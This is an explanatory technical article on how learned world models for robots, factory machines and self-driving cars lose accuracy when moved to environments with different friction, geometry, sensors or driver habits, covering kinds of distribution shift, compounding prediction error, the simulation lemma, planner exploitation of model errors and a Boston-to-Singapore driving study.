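# Transfer of learned world models to physical environments with different geometry, materials or dynamics

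## What a learned world model is and how physical environments differ

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts the next state or observation of an environment from the current one and an action. A warehouse robot's world model predicts where a box will end up after a push, and a car's might predict the car's speed a tenth of a second after the brakes come on. A training procedure adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its predictions match recordings of what happened next.

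Control engineers were fitting models of vehicles and chemical plants to data long before neural networks became the usual tool, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats today's work as a continuation of theirs. The term "world model" is still used loosely, for video generators, learned simulators and models that output actions along with predictions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by its function, as a model that takes a history of observations and actions, and optionally a planned sequence of further actions, and predicts how the task-relevant parts of the environment will change. Under this definition, a world model does not have to generate realistic images.

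The source environment is the one in which a model was trained, and the target environment is the one to which its users move it, such as a second city, a second milling machine, or the same warehouse with a new floor. Zero-shot transfer means using the model in the target with no training or adjustment on target data. Predictions often get worse after a move. The causes vary a good deal from case to case, and so do the possible repairs, so it helps to specify exactly what has changed.

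### States, actions and hidden parameters

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) introduces the subject with the Markov decision process, the usual starting point. In this process, an agent takes an action and the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For a braking car, the state might be its position and speed, and the action the pressure on the brake pedal. The dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state.

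An observation is what the sensors record, and it usually omits part of the state. A single camera image shows where a car is but not how fast it is going. Many world models therefore take a sequence of recent observations and actions as input, from which they can infer some of the missing information.

Zhu writes the dynamics as p(next state | state, action, environment), where the bar means "given", and assumes that nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Replacing the environment's name by the physical property that sets it apart gives the form most useful for thinking about transfer:

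p(s′ | s, a, θ)

Here s is the present state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and θ is a hidden parameter, a property such as friction that affects the outcome but is not among the model's inputs. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) introduced this formulation for families of related tasks, with θ fixed during each task. *LeMémoire* (2026) uses the word "world" only for an environment under one fixed value of its hidden dynamics.

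### What world models predict, and what for

The simplest kind of world model predicts physical variables such as speeds, temperatures and forces. Its errors are measured in physical units such as metres or degrees, so an engineer can immediately judge whether they matter.

A second approach predicts latent states. An encoder network compresses each observation into a latent state, and a predictor maps that state and an action to the next latent state. Many of these models never convert the predicted state back into an image. Compression can help transfer by discarding sensor noise and constant offsets specific to one machine. It can also discard properties that matter in the new environment but never varied in the source, where they contributed nothing to prediction.

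Video models predict the images themselves. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) presented in February, generates camera and lidar scenes for driving simulation (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Its scenes include the Golden Gate Bridge under light snow and a tropical street covered in snow. The images do not show whether a simulated car on that street would also need a longer distance to stop. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that visually plausible output does not show that a model captures the effects of actions.

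The boundaries are porous. A model can predict in latent space and then decode the result into sensor readings, as some factory models do.

These predictions have four main uses. In planning, a program tries out candidate actions in the model before the machine carries one out. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm pushes a box this way. A planner samples actions, the model predicts the latent state after each, and the planner favors the actions whose predicted state is closest to the latent state of a goal image. Developers can also use the model to train a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, or to test a finished one. Baidu's Apollo World, announced in November 2026, is used for both in autonomous driving, according to TechNode's *Baidu launches Apollo World model to train robotaxis in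 simulated environments* (2026).

World models are also used to monitor machines for faults. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand industrial machines, defines a fault as a structured departure from how a healthy machine would respond to the same command under the same conditions. A model transferred poorly from one healthy machine to another can produce the same kind of departure even when nothing is broken.

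### Braking from 50 km/h

When a car brakes as hard as its tyres allow on a level road, friction supplies a force μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, m is the car's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of μg, so a car travelling at speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), whatever its mass. This excludes the distance it covers before the driver reacts. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the formula gives about 14 m for μ = 0.7 and about 28 m for μ = 0.35.

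Most authorities use a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.7 for dry asphalt, according to Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong*, which gives values as low as 0.4 for a wet road and 0.1 for bald tyres on a very wet day. Britain's Highway Code, in *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, gives stopping distances of at least double the dry figure in the wet and up to ten times it on ice or snow. Halving μ doubles the braking distance, so 0.35 fits the rule for rain, but it is pessimistic for a car on good tyres. Müller and Müller's *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests* reports coefficients between 0.5 and 1.05 across dry, moist and wet roads, based on 2,080 measurements from hard braking at 32 points in and around Berlin.

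| Road and tyres | μ | Braking distance from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value on dry asphalt, Müller and Müller | 1.05 | 9.4 m |
| Usual textbook dry road | 0.70 | 14.0 m |
| Lowest value on dry, moist or wet roads, Müller and Müller | 0.50 | 19.7 m |
| Wet road, Chalkdust | 0.40 | 24.6 m |
| Half the textbook friction | 0.35 | 28.1 m |
| Bald tyres on a very wet day, Chalkdust | 0.10 | 98.3 m |

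Suppose that a very small world model receives the car's speed v and a brake signal b, which is 1 for full braking and 0 for none. It predicts the speed a tenth of a second later as v − w·b, with a single adjustable weight w. After training on the road with μ = 0.7, w settles at 0.69 m/s. This is the product of friction, gravity and the length of the time step, which cannot be separated using the recordings. Because friction was never an input, its value is now part of the weight, and later observations cannot change it.

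On the road with μ = 0.35, the car's speed actually falls by 0.34 m/s per step. The model still predicts that the car will stop after 14 m, but at that point the car is moving at 35 km/h.

Even a network with millions of weights instead of one need not represent friction separately. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, examined a latent world model on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They found that the task's original code had attached friction to the wrong part of the physics engine, so the pusher and block met without friction in all the training data. A predictor can fit such data perfectly with one fixed law of motion, without encoding friction. When the researchers made the floor slippery partway through a run, the error in the block's predicted position one step ahead rose to 2.8 times its value on the unchanged floor. This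 result comes from one simulated task, but in any task a predictor can fit its training data without encoding whatever stays fixed in it.

Adding slippery roads to the recordings does not help by itself. Suppose that half the braking data comes from each road, and friction is still not an input. A model trained to minimise squared error will then predict the average deceleration, about 5.2 m/s², which corresponds to a stop after 18.7 m and is wrong on both roads. In general such a model can learn at best

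p(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a, θ) · p(θ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the values of θ, and the last factor is how often each value went with that state and action in the source recordings. A probabilistic model can do better than the bare average and predict two possible outcomes with the right odds. Those odds still belong to the source. They hold in a rainier city only by luck.

The last factor can hide a correlation that comes from behavior rather than physics. If drivers in the source environment slow down in the rain, a low speed is evidence of a slippery road, and the fitted model will rely on that correlation. The correlation disappears in a city where people drive just as fast in the wet, even though cars there obey the same physics.

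### Kinds of shift

Covariate shift means that different states occur in the target environment than in training, while the same state and action still lead to the same outcome. This happens when a driving model trained in city traffic is used on the motorway. Braking from 110 km/h follows the same law as braking from 50 km/h, but the training recordings contain no examples of it. Covariate shift does little harm if the model has learned that law, but its predictions may be badly wrong if it has only memorised what happens in states close to its training data.

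The factory example comes from virtual metrology, the practice of predicting a product's quality from the machine's sensor data instead of measuring it. In semiconductor production data, *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports sensor trajectories that drift substantially over time, and labels the drift covariate shift. The measured quality values also rise gradually from month to month. Inputs and outputs can both drift while the relation between them stays the same, but the drift does not prove that it has, and real data seldom includes such proof.

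In a dynamics shift, the same recorded state and action lead to a different outcome in the target. The braking example is one if the car records only its speed and brake signal. In a factory, the walls of a plasma chamber collect deposits, and the same recipe with the same gauge readings then etches a wafer to a different depth. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, state the condition formally: the probabilities of the next state differ between training and test for *some* combination of state and action. (Khan and Šiljak use the older statistical name, concept shift.)

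A shift may change the outcomes of only some actions. Braking gently at 2 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of only about 0.2, which both roads supply, so the model predicts gentle braking equally well on either. The outcomes differ only when the driver tries to brake harder than 3.4 m/s². A car could therefore run in the target environment for weeks with excellent prediction scores before the first emergency stop revealed the shift.

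Schema shift means that the target has different sensors, channels or units. For example, a robotaxi company might fit its next vehicle with fewer lidars. *World Models for Cross-Machine CNC Transfer under Partial Sensor Overlap* (Bouaziz, Ostertag and Demasles, 2026) studies schema shift between two computer-controlled milling machines. The first has 17 sensor channels, and the second shares only 10 of them. A network trained on the first machine needs 17 inputs, but filling the gaps with zeros is dangerous because a torque of zero can be a real reading. The model therefore also receives a mask that marks each channel as present or absent. *FactoryNet* (2026), a dataset covering seven kinds of machine, similarly records missing signals as null instead of dropping them.

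Bouaziz and colleagues count a change of units as "domain shift", along with changed dynamics. It seems more natural to treat units as part of the schema, since a conversion factor fully corrects for a change of units but not for a worn tool.

Differences in command conventions corrupt the action data. One milling machine logged its feed commands in millimetres per second and the other in millimetres per minute, a factor of 60. Spindle speed was in degrees per second on one machine and revolutions per minute on the other, a factor of 6. A model that ignores units cannot distinguish these mismatches from a dynamics shift, because the command "3000" produces a different motion on each machine. Bouaziz and colleagues found the mismatches in an audit before training, and confirmed the spindle factor from the rate at which the recorded positions changed. In road vehicles, a brake command of 0.5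 may request half the maximum hydraulic pressure in one vehicle and half the maximum deceleration in another. Actuation delays also change the effect of a command, and they are harder to spot than a wrong unit because every logged number looks right. Zhang and colleagues include delayed actuation among their test cases.

Physical environments also differ in how other agents behave. When a car signals and edges into a gap, other drivers may habitually yield in one place and close up in another, even when the recorded positions and speeds are the same. In a factory, an operator may turn down the feed by hand on hearing the tool chatter, while colleagues on the next shift never do. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) treats a partner's strategy as a hidden parameter of the dynamics, so human habits are represented mathematically in the same way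 as friction. The analogy is good but imperfect because people can change strategy partway through a manoeuvre, so the formulation lets the hidden parameter change during an episode.

### Families of environments

A contextual Markov decision process is a family of environments indexed by a context variable. Fix the variable, and what remains is one ordinary environment with its own dynamics; change it, and the rules may change. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave the idea its name. One of their illustrations is medical: a diabetic patient's sugar levels follow a course that depends heavily on age and gender, and neither changes in the middle of a measurement. (The word "context" has a second use in this field, for a set of recent transitions that a model receives as evidence about its surroundings. The context variable is the fact itself.)

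Adding age to the state is mathematically valid, but Hallak and colleagues object that it makes the model larger and worse at generalising, because no transition leads from a state with one context to a state with another. The enlarged transition table is mostly zeros, and separate small tables hold the same information.

Later work differs on whether the agent can observe the variable. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that the agent observes it fully, and gives friction coefficient, elastic modulus and mass as typical examples. The hidden-parameter version assumes that the agent does not. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) notes that when terrain friction is unrecorded, the recorded state may be perfectly accurate, with all the uncertainty coming from the friction. More accurate cameras and speedometers would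 not reduce that uncertainty.

Treating new geometry as covariate shift and new materials as dynamics shift is a reasonable first guess, because cameras and lidar record shapes, while friction and stiffness rarely show in an image. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) proposes a related split of the context variable into behavioural rules and a second part covering layout, geometry and location, but allows either part to affect the transitions. Even in the paper's simple FourRooms simulation, an unfamiliar room can produce inputs that are new to the model or similar to its training data, depending on whether those inputs are map coordinates or distances to the walls.

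The braking formula shows why the match is only a first guess. Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* (2024) gives the version in the Danish road standards, which adds the road's gradient s to the friction coefficient, making the distance v²/(2g(μ + s)), with s negative downhill. A 5% descent lengthens the 14 m stop to 15 m and the 28 m stop to 33 m. Although gradient is purely geometric, a steep descent is an unfamiliar state for the model only if the car records its pitch; otherwise it has the same effect on the model as a slightly slippery surface.

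A milling cutter behaves similarly. If it is modelled as a rod clamped at one end, its deflection under a sideways force is proportional to the cube of its free length and inversely proportional to the stiffness of its material. A tool that sticks out 75 mm instead of 60 mm therefore bends almost twice as much. If the machine's log lacks the tool length, this change is a dynamics shift for a model trained on the shorter tool, even though only the tool's shape has changed. Differences in equipment, such as a slower valve or a stronger motor, also usually appear as dynamics shifts, because logs record the controller's commands but seldom the hardware properties that determine the response.

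### Is a wet road a new state or a new law?

The kind of shift a model faces depends on both the environment and what the model's recordings include. Suppose two cars drive down the same wet street. The first car's model was trained with readings from a wetness sensor as an input, so wet asphalt is a region of its state space that training may or may not have covered, and the change is a covariate shift. The second car records only speed and brake signal. The same values now lead to a longer stop, which is a dynamics shift. Calling a road "out of distribution" therefore has no definite meaning without specifying what the model receives.

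If engineers train the first car's model on recordings from rainy days, it will learn to link the wetness reading to longer stops. The second car's model, trained on the same recordings, will predict the muddled average from the earlier example unless it can infer the friction from how the car has been responding.

Real sensors fall between the two. Müller and Müller worked on a procedure that estimates a range for the maximum friction from data a car already has or can obtain, such as outside temperature, speed, rain intensity and weather station reports. A range is about the best one can expect, because dry asphalt alone gave them coefficients from 0.66 to 1.05, which correspond to stopping distances from 50 km/h of 14.9 to 9.4 m. They attribute the scatter to different varieties of asphalt along the route. Measuring the road surface directly helped less than one would expect. Readings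 from a standard pendulum device, which slides a rubber block over the wetted surface, barely correlated with how well their car braked on the same spots in the dry (r = 0.07), and only weakly in the wet (r = 0.34). A wetness reading therefore moves part of the change in friction into the state and leaves the rest in the hidden parameter.

The properties of a physical environment can also change over time. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of context variable: one drawn once per episode, one that changes over time, and one whose changes depend on the state or the agent's actions. A drying road is an example of the second kind. The plasma chamber is an example of the third and is more troublesome, because each wafer it processes adds to the deposits, so a value of θ that was correct yesterday becomes wrong through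 normal use.

Recording a property does not guarantee that the model can use it. Suliga and colleagues tested their box-pushing robot with a hidden weight that moved the box's centre of mass to the right, and separately with a visible cloth under half of the track that made the friction uneven. By the definitions, the hidden weight is a dynamics shift, while the cloth could be classed as a covariate shift because it changes the images. Over 30 runs in each condition, the pretrained model's success rate fell from 86.7% to 0% with the weight and to 3.3% with the cloth. The model presumably did badly with the cloth because nothing in its training had connected a strip of fabric with a box that turns as it slides. Training on recordings that include cloths could teach it that connection. Pictures of the resting box cannot show the effect of the hidden weight, so the robot has to push the box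 and record how it moves.

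## How a small prediction error grows into a wrong decision

When a world model moves to a new environment without retraining, its predictions stay the same while the outcomes change. Working out how wrong it becomes requires a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual one is total variation distance, which lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh define as half the summed differences between the probabilities of each outcome:

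d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose a robot pushes a box towards a line on the floor. In the source warehouse, the box reaches the line in 90% of pushes and stops short in 10%. In the target environment, it reaches the line in 60% and stops short in 40%. For this state and this push, the distance between the two environments is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

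### Why more source data does not help

Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality: the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Write S for the true probabilities in the source, T for those in the target, and M for the model's prediction. Then d(S, T) ≤ d(S, M) + d(M, T), and rearranging gives

d(M, T) ≥ d(S, T) − d(S, M).

The error in the target is at least the gap between the environments minus the error in the source. If the model is perfect in the source (M = S), its target error equals the gap, here 0.3. A model with a source error of 0.05 has a target error between 0.25 and 0.35, and where it falls in that range depends on chance. Collecting more recordings in the source warehouse moves the source error towards 0 and the target error towards 0.3.

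A model that predicts 75% for both warehouses is off by 0.15 in each, and any other single prediction does worse in one of them. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) uses the triangle inequality to prove a similar trade-off for classifiers whose subjects change in response to them. Target data helps, but a small sample is noisy. In *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples* (2024), the error bound for an agent that learns from source data alone depends only on the gap between source and target, and mixing in a small target dataset adds a term for this noise.

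The inequality assumes that the model receives the same inputs in the source and target environments and so makes the same prediction. If the model also receives recent transitions that reveal how slippery the floor is, the comparison has to include them, and the gap may shrink. Under pure covariate shift the gap is zero, so more source data can help if it covers the states the agent will visit in the target environment.

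Total variation distance is also a crude measure for positions. If the box always stops at one spot on the first floor and at a spot one millimetre away on the second, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the spots were a metre apart. The triangle inequality also holds for errors in metres, a better unit for what follows.

### How errors grow over a rollout

Oh uses "rollout" only for a sequence of imagined transitions and "trajectory" for a sequence of real ones. The first prediction in a rollout starts from a real state, and each later one starts from the model's previous output.

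Let eₜ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after t steps. Even from the correct state, the model's next prediction may be off by up to ε. It also starts from a state that is already wrong by eₜ, and one step can stretch that difference by a factor of at most L, the sensitivity (mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant). So eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε. Starting from zero, the limit is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three, which sums to

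eₜ ≤ ε(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply εt when L is 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proved a version of this for probabilistic models.

| Sensitivity L | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

The table uses ε = 0.01. If the unit is metres, an error of one centimetre per step can grow to 10 cm, 50 cm or 11.6 m after 50 steps, depending on L. At L = 1.1, halving the one-step error delays a given long-run error by only about seven steps.

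Roughly, L below 1 describes stable systems, such as an oven that settles to the same temperature from slightly different starting points. L above 1 describes unstable ones, such as a pole balanced on end, where a small difference in angle soon becomes a large one. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) trained neural networks on simulated linear systems and varied the eigenvalue, the number that determines whether disturbances die out. With eigenvalues below 1, the prediction error soon levelled off. It rose quickly as the eigenvalue approached 1, and above 1 it diverged too fast to plot. The term "compounding error" is therefore misleading for many well-damped machines, where the error levels off.

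If ε is the model's error on real states, L has to be the model's sensitivity. Using the physical system's sensitivity instead requires ε to hold on the *predicted* states, which may resemble nothing in the recordings.

The direction of the errors also matters. Independent errors that average to zero partly cancel, so at L = 1 fifty errors of typical size 0.01 add up to about 0.07. A wrong hidden parameter usually shifts every prediction in the same direction, as in the braking example, and the total can then realistically reach the full 0.5. A dynamics shift is therefore worse than ordinary noise of the same size.

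One way to avoid recursive error is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) trains a model to predict a whole block of future states in one call, though a block predicted with the source's physics is still wrong in the target. Another way to limit error is to replan from a fresh observation after each action. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compared this with planning entirely from predicted states, in episodes of up to 100 steps. Replanning raised success from 23% to 30% when the planner looked five steps ahead, and from 36% to 52% when it looked thirty steps ahead. Fresh observations correct the starting state but don't improve the model's predictions of what follows.

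### The simulation lemma

We can't tell from a prediction error in metres how much worse the resulting behaviour will be. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, measures behaviour by the value of a policy, which is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If each step earns a reward between 0 and R, the value cannot exceed R/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is a rough planning horizon, or 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

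The simulation lemma limits how far a model can misjudge a policy's value. It goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a modern statement. Suppose the rewards are known and, for every state and action, the model's next-state probabilities are within total variation distance ε of the true ones. Then for any policy

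|V − V̂| ≤ γεR/(1 − γ)²,

where V is the true value and V̂ the value in the model. (Constants vary between papers. Lobel and Parr measure the summed differences without halving them, and *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has an extra factor of 2 because its rewards run from −R to R.)

To prove the lemma, let Δ be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. Each value equals the present reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The present rewards are the same, so any difference comes from the second term. If the model assigns a share ε of the probability to the wrong next states, the expected value changes by at most ε times the range of values, or εR/(1 − γ). The model's value for the next state may also be wrong by at most Δ. Hence Δ ≤ γεR/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

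The lemma compares any two environments, so V̂ does not have to come from a learned model. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) applies the lemma to a source and a target environment with similar dynamics, to bound how much value a policy can lose when it is transferred.

With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.9 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, and 99 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99. Over a hundred-step horizon, the limit therefore guarantees almost nothing, even for a model that is 99% right at every step.

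Part of that pessimism comes from the proof. As Lobel and Parr point out, the recursion adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced. Their exact limit for the same case, 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), is 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. They also construct a pair of environments that reaches this limit. For example, a robot might earn a reward of 1 for each step it stays on its feet. It never falls on the source floor, but on the target floor it has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and cannot get up again. At γ = 0.99, the source model predicts a value of 100, while the true value is 50.3.

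So the worst case can happen, but ε alone cannot show whether it will. If a model misplaces 1% of the probability between two equally good resting places for a box, the value error is zero. The lemma also takes ε from the worst state anywhere, so one corner of the factory where the model is completely wrong can set ε to 1, even if the robot never goes there. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead uses the average error over the states that the policy visits in the model. This average is more informative, but anyone transferring a model still has to measure the error against the target environment. The lemma is most useful as a warning about long horizons. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites the squared dependence on horizon as the reason some methods keep rollouts below ten steps.

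A limit on value error also limits the loss from a wrong decision. An agent that adopts the best policy according to its model loses at most twice that limit compared with the truly best policy, because the model may undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue the one the agent adopts.

### How planning picks out the errors

Suppose a hundred plans are equally good in reality and the model's errors are random. A planner will choose the plan whose error makes it look best. The model therefore overestimates the chosen plan, even though it is right on average across all hundred. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this effect at about σ√(2 log N) for N such plans with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. For the 9,000 plans that the paper's planner evaluates, this is roughly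 4σ. A real planner adapts its candidates as it searches, so the formula is only a guide.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much prediction errors can worsen a planner's choice, without any assumption about randomness. Each plan has a cost, such as the final distance from a goal. Let g be the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans under consideration. The chosen plan's true cost is at most its predicted cost plus g. Its predicted cost is no higher than that of the truly best plan, because the planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The best plan's predicted cost is at most its true cost plus g. The chosen plan's true cost therefore exceeds the best plan's by at most 2g. Overestimating a cost does harm only by hiding a good plan, while underestimating one can make any bad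 plan look best.

Searching longer for a plan can produce a worse one. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this with DINO-WM, a publicly released latent world model, on Wall, a simulated task of reaching a goal through a door between two rooms. Their planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats. After 11 rounds, its plans solved 56% of the problems. After 30 rounds they solved 39%, although the predicted cost had kept falling, and after 60 rounds they solved 28%. Limiting the actions to the range in the training data raised the 30-round figure to only 52%.

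Wall is an extreme case because the position labels in its training data disagree with the images, and the bad plans exploited that flaw. But in seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tried, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or less. Penalizing plans whose actions do not match the model's own predicted movements raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining.

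None of those models had been transferred to a new environment. Transfer adds situations where the model is wrong, so one would expect this problem to become more common. Jia and colleagues offer some indirect support. They sorted planning failures into search failures, where the planner never tried a good plan that the model would have ranked above the chosen one, and scoring failures, where the model ranked a bad plan above a good one. On Push-T, 17 of 20 failures were search failures. When they degraded only the model, by reducing its numerical precision, the failures became scoring failures.

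On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, prediction errors reduced the cost function's ability to separate successes from failures almost to chance. It scored 0.94 on the images the arm actually reached, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but 0.54 on the model's predictions of those images. Averaging the actions from similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 tasks, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

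A failed plan does not prove that the model is at fault, because the planner can also cause failures. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) changed how the planner samples actions while keeping the models fixed, and success rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. A more sophisticated optimiser also does not always exploit errors more. In the simulated navigation tests of *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated reward by nearly the same amount, and combining gradients with sampling led to no more overestimation than sampling alone. Part of this overestimation came from the value estimate, which the training method deliberately biases upward.

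### Objective mismatch

Training minimises a model's average error over the recordings, but a decision depends on the error in the few states where the options are nearly equal or a mistake has serious consequences. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem objective mismatch. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys work on the problem.

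A robot that pushes boxes across a loading bay might spend 990 of every 1,000 steps on open floor and 10 beside a ledge. Model A's predictions are off by 1 cm everywhere, while model B's are off by 0.5 cm on the open floor and 20 cm at the ledge. Model B has the lower average error, 0.7 cm, but its large error at the ledge makes the robot drop boxes.

Recent evidence points the same way, though each piece is thin. You et al. trained three models on Push-T whose validation losses ranged only from 0.0089 to 0.0103, yet their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all their runs, the rank correlation between loss and success was 0.024. Because the losses were so close together, this result shows only that small differences in loss are uninformative. Larger differences might still predict success. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared models with a sevenfold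 range of one-step error on TwoRoom, another task with two rooms and a door. Models with lower error succeeded more often on nearby goals, but on distant goals the two most accurate models finished farther away than random actions did. That comparison has only three models, and a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), attributes the failures on distant goals to the planner's objective rather than the predictions.

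Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, studied which part of a model's prediction error harms planning. They ran 300 action sequences from one starting state and split the model's error into a part common to all the sequences and a part specific to each. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the action-specific part gave a better ranking of the actions than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error.

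An error shared by all the predictions can also lead to a wrong decision. If two pushes would leave a box at 8 m and 11 m and the goal is at 10 m, the second push is better. If the model adds 3 m to both predictions, the first looks better. In a test of another model, Min and colleagues found that correcting the shared part of the error helped more on two tasks, so there is no general rule about which part to fix.

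The mismatch matters more when the environment changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that it is often tolerable while the task stays the same, because the model can specialise in the states its own policy visits. After a change, those may be the wrong states. If the robot moves to a loading bay where 100 of every 1,000 steps are beside a ledge, model A's average error is still 1 cm, but model B's rises to 2.5 cm. Model B ranked ahead of model A on the source recordings, even though the physics and both models are the same in the two bays.

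## Driving models moved from one city to another

A driving model moved from Boston to Singapore has to handle unfamiliar streets and predict the behavior of other road users, which depends on local rules and habits. The car's laws of motion stay the same. The table sorts the main differences between cities by the kind of shift they usually cause.

| What changes | Usual kind of shift |
|---|---|
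| Junction layout, lane width | Covariate shift: cameras and maps record the shape, and the car responds to steering as before |
| Lane markings | Covariate shift for a new design, dynamics shift where the same marking has a different meaning |
| Traffic signals | Covariate shift for a new design, dynamics shift where the same light permits different moves |
| Side of the road | Covariate shift for the car's own motion, dynamics shift for other traffic if nothing in view reveals the side |
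| Road surface | Dynamics shift, unless the car records friction |
| Camera set-up | Schema shift |
| Other drivers' habits | Dynamics shift |

Traffic rules become part of the dynamics a driving model has to learn. For example, drivers in Massachusetts may turn right on red unless a sign forbids it, while drivers in Singapore may turn left on red only where a sign allows it. If there is no sign, a model should predict that a car waiting to make this turn will go at the next gap in traffic in Massachusetts but wait for the green light in Singapore, even though the two scenes can look the same apart from being mirrored.

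The effect of changing cameras is easy to underestimate. Mounting a camera half a metre higher doesn't change the number of images or pixels, but the same pixel corresponds to a different distance along the road. Someone who knows about this difference can correct for it, as with the mismatched units on the milling machines.

Most of the systems that researchers have moved between cities are policies, which output a path for the car. For a policy, the right action can also change between cities. The definitions of shift don't cover this change because they concern only what follows an action. For example, on an empty two-way street, a car should keep right in Boston and left in Singapore, even though the same steering command moves it the same way in both cities.

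### A latent world model in Boston and Singapore

*Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LAW, a driving system that contains a world model. An encoder compresses the camera images into latent vectors, and a decoder turns these into a planned path, a series of points where the car should be over the next few seconds. The world model predicts the next frame's latent vectors from the current ones and the planned path. During training, the system compares this prediction with what the encoder extracts from the real next frame, and the planned path with the one the human driver took.

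LAW plans its path from the present latent vectors alone. The world model affects the path through training, by training the encoder to keep information that helps predict the future. LAW therefore drives as a policy and does not search through imagined futures as the box-pushing planners did. Zeng and Dong's review, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), and the related-work discussion in *Latent-WAM* (2026) both class LAW with the planners rather than the simulators.

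In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) trained LAW in one city and tested it in another without adjusting it. They used nuScenes, a small public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, with 2.1 hours of training data from Boston, 1.7 hours from Singapore, and about 25 minutes of test data from each. The model plans three seconds ahead. Its trajectory error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and its collision rate is how often the planned path hits something in the recording.

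With LAW's original encoder, a Swin Transformer whose earlier training consisted of labelling everyday photographs, the results were as follows.

| Trained in | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.60 m, 0.32% collisions | 5.86 m, 6.19% collisions |
| Singapore | 1.11 m, 0.62% collisions | 0.87 m, 0.58% collisions |

Moving the Boston model to Singapore multiplied its error by almost ten and its collision rate by nineteen, while moving the Singapore model to Boston raised its error by only 28%. A model trained on both cities had an error of 0.69 m on the combined test set, so an ordinary mixed test would not have shown these increases.

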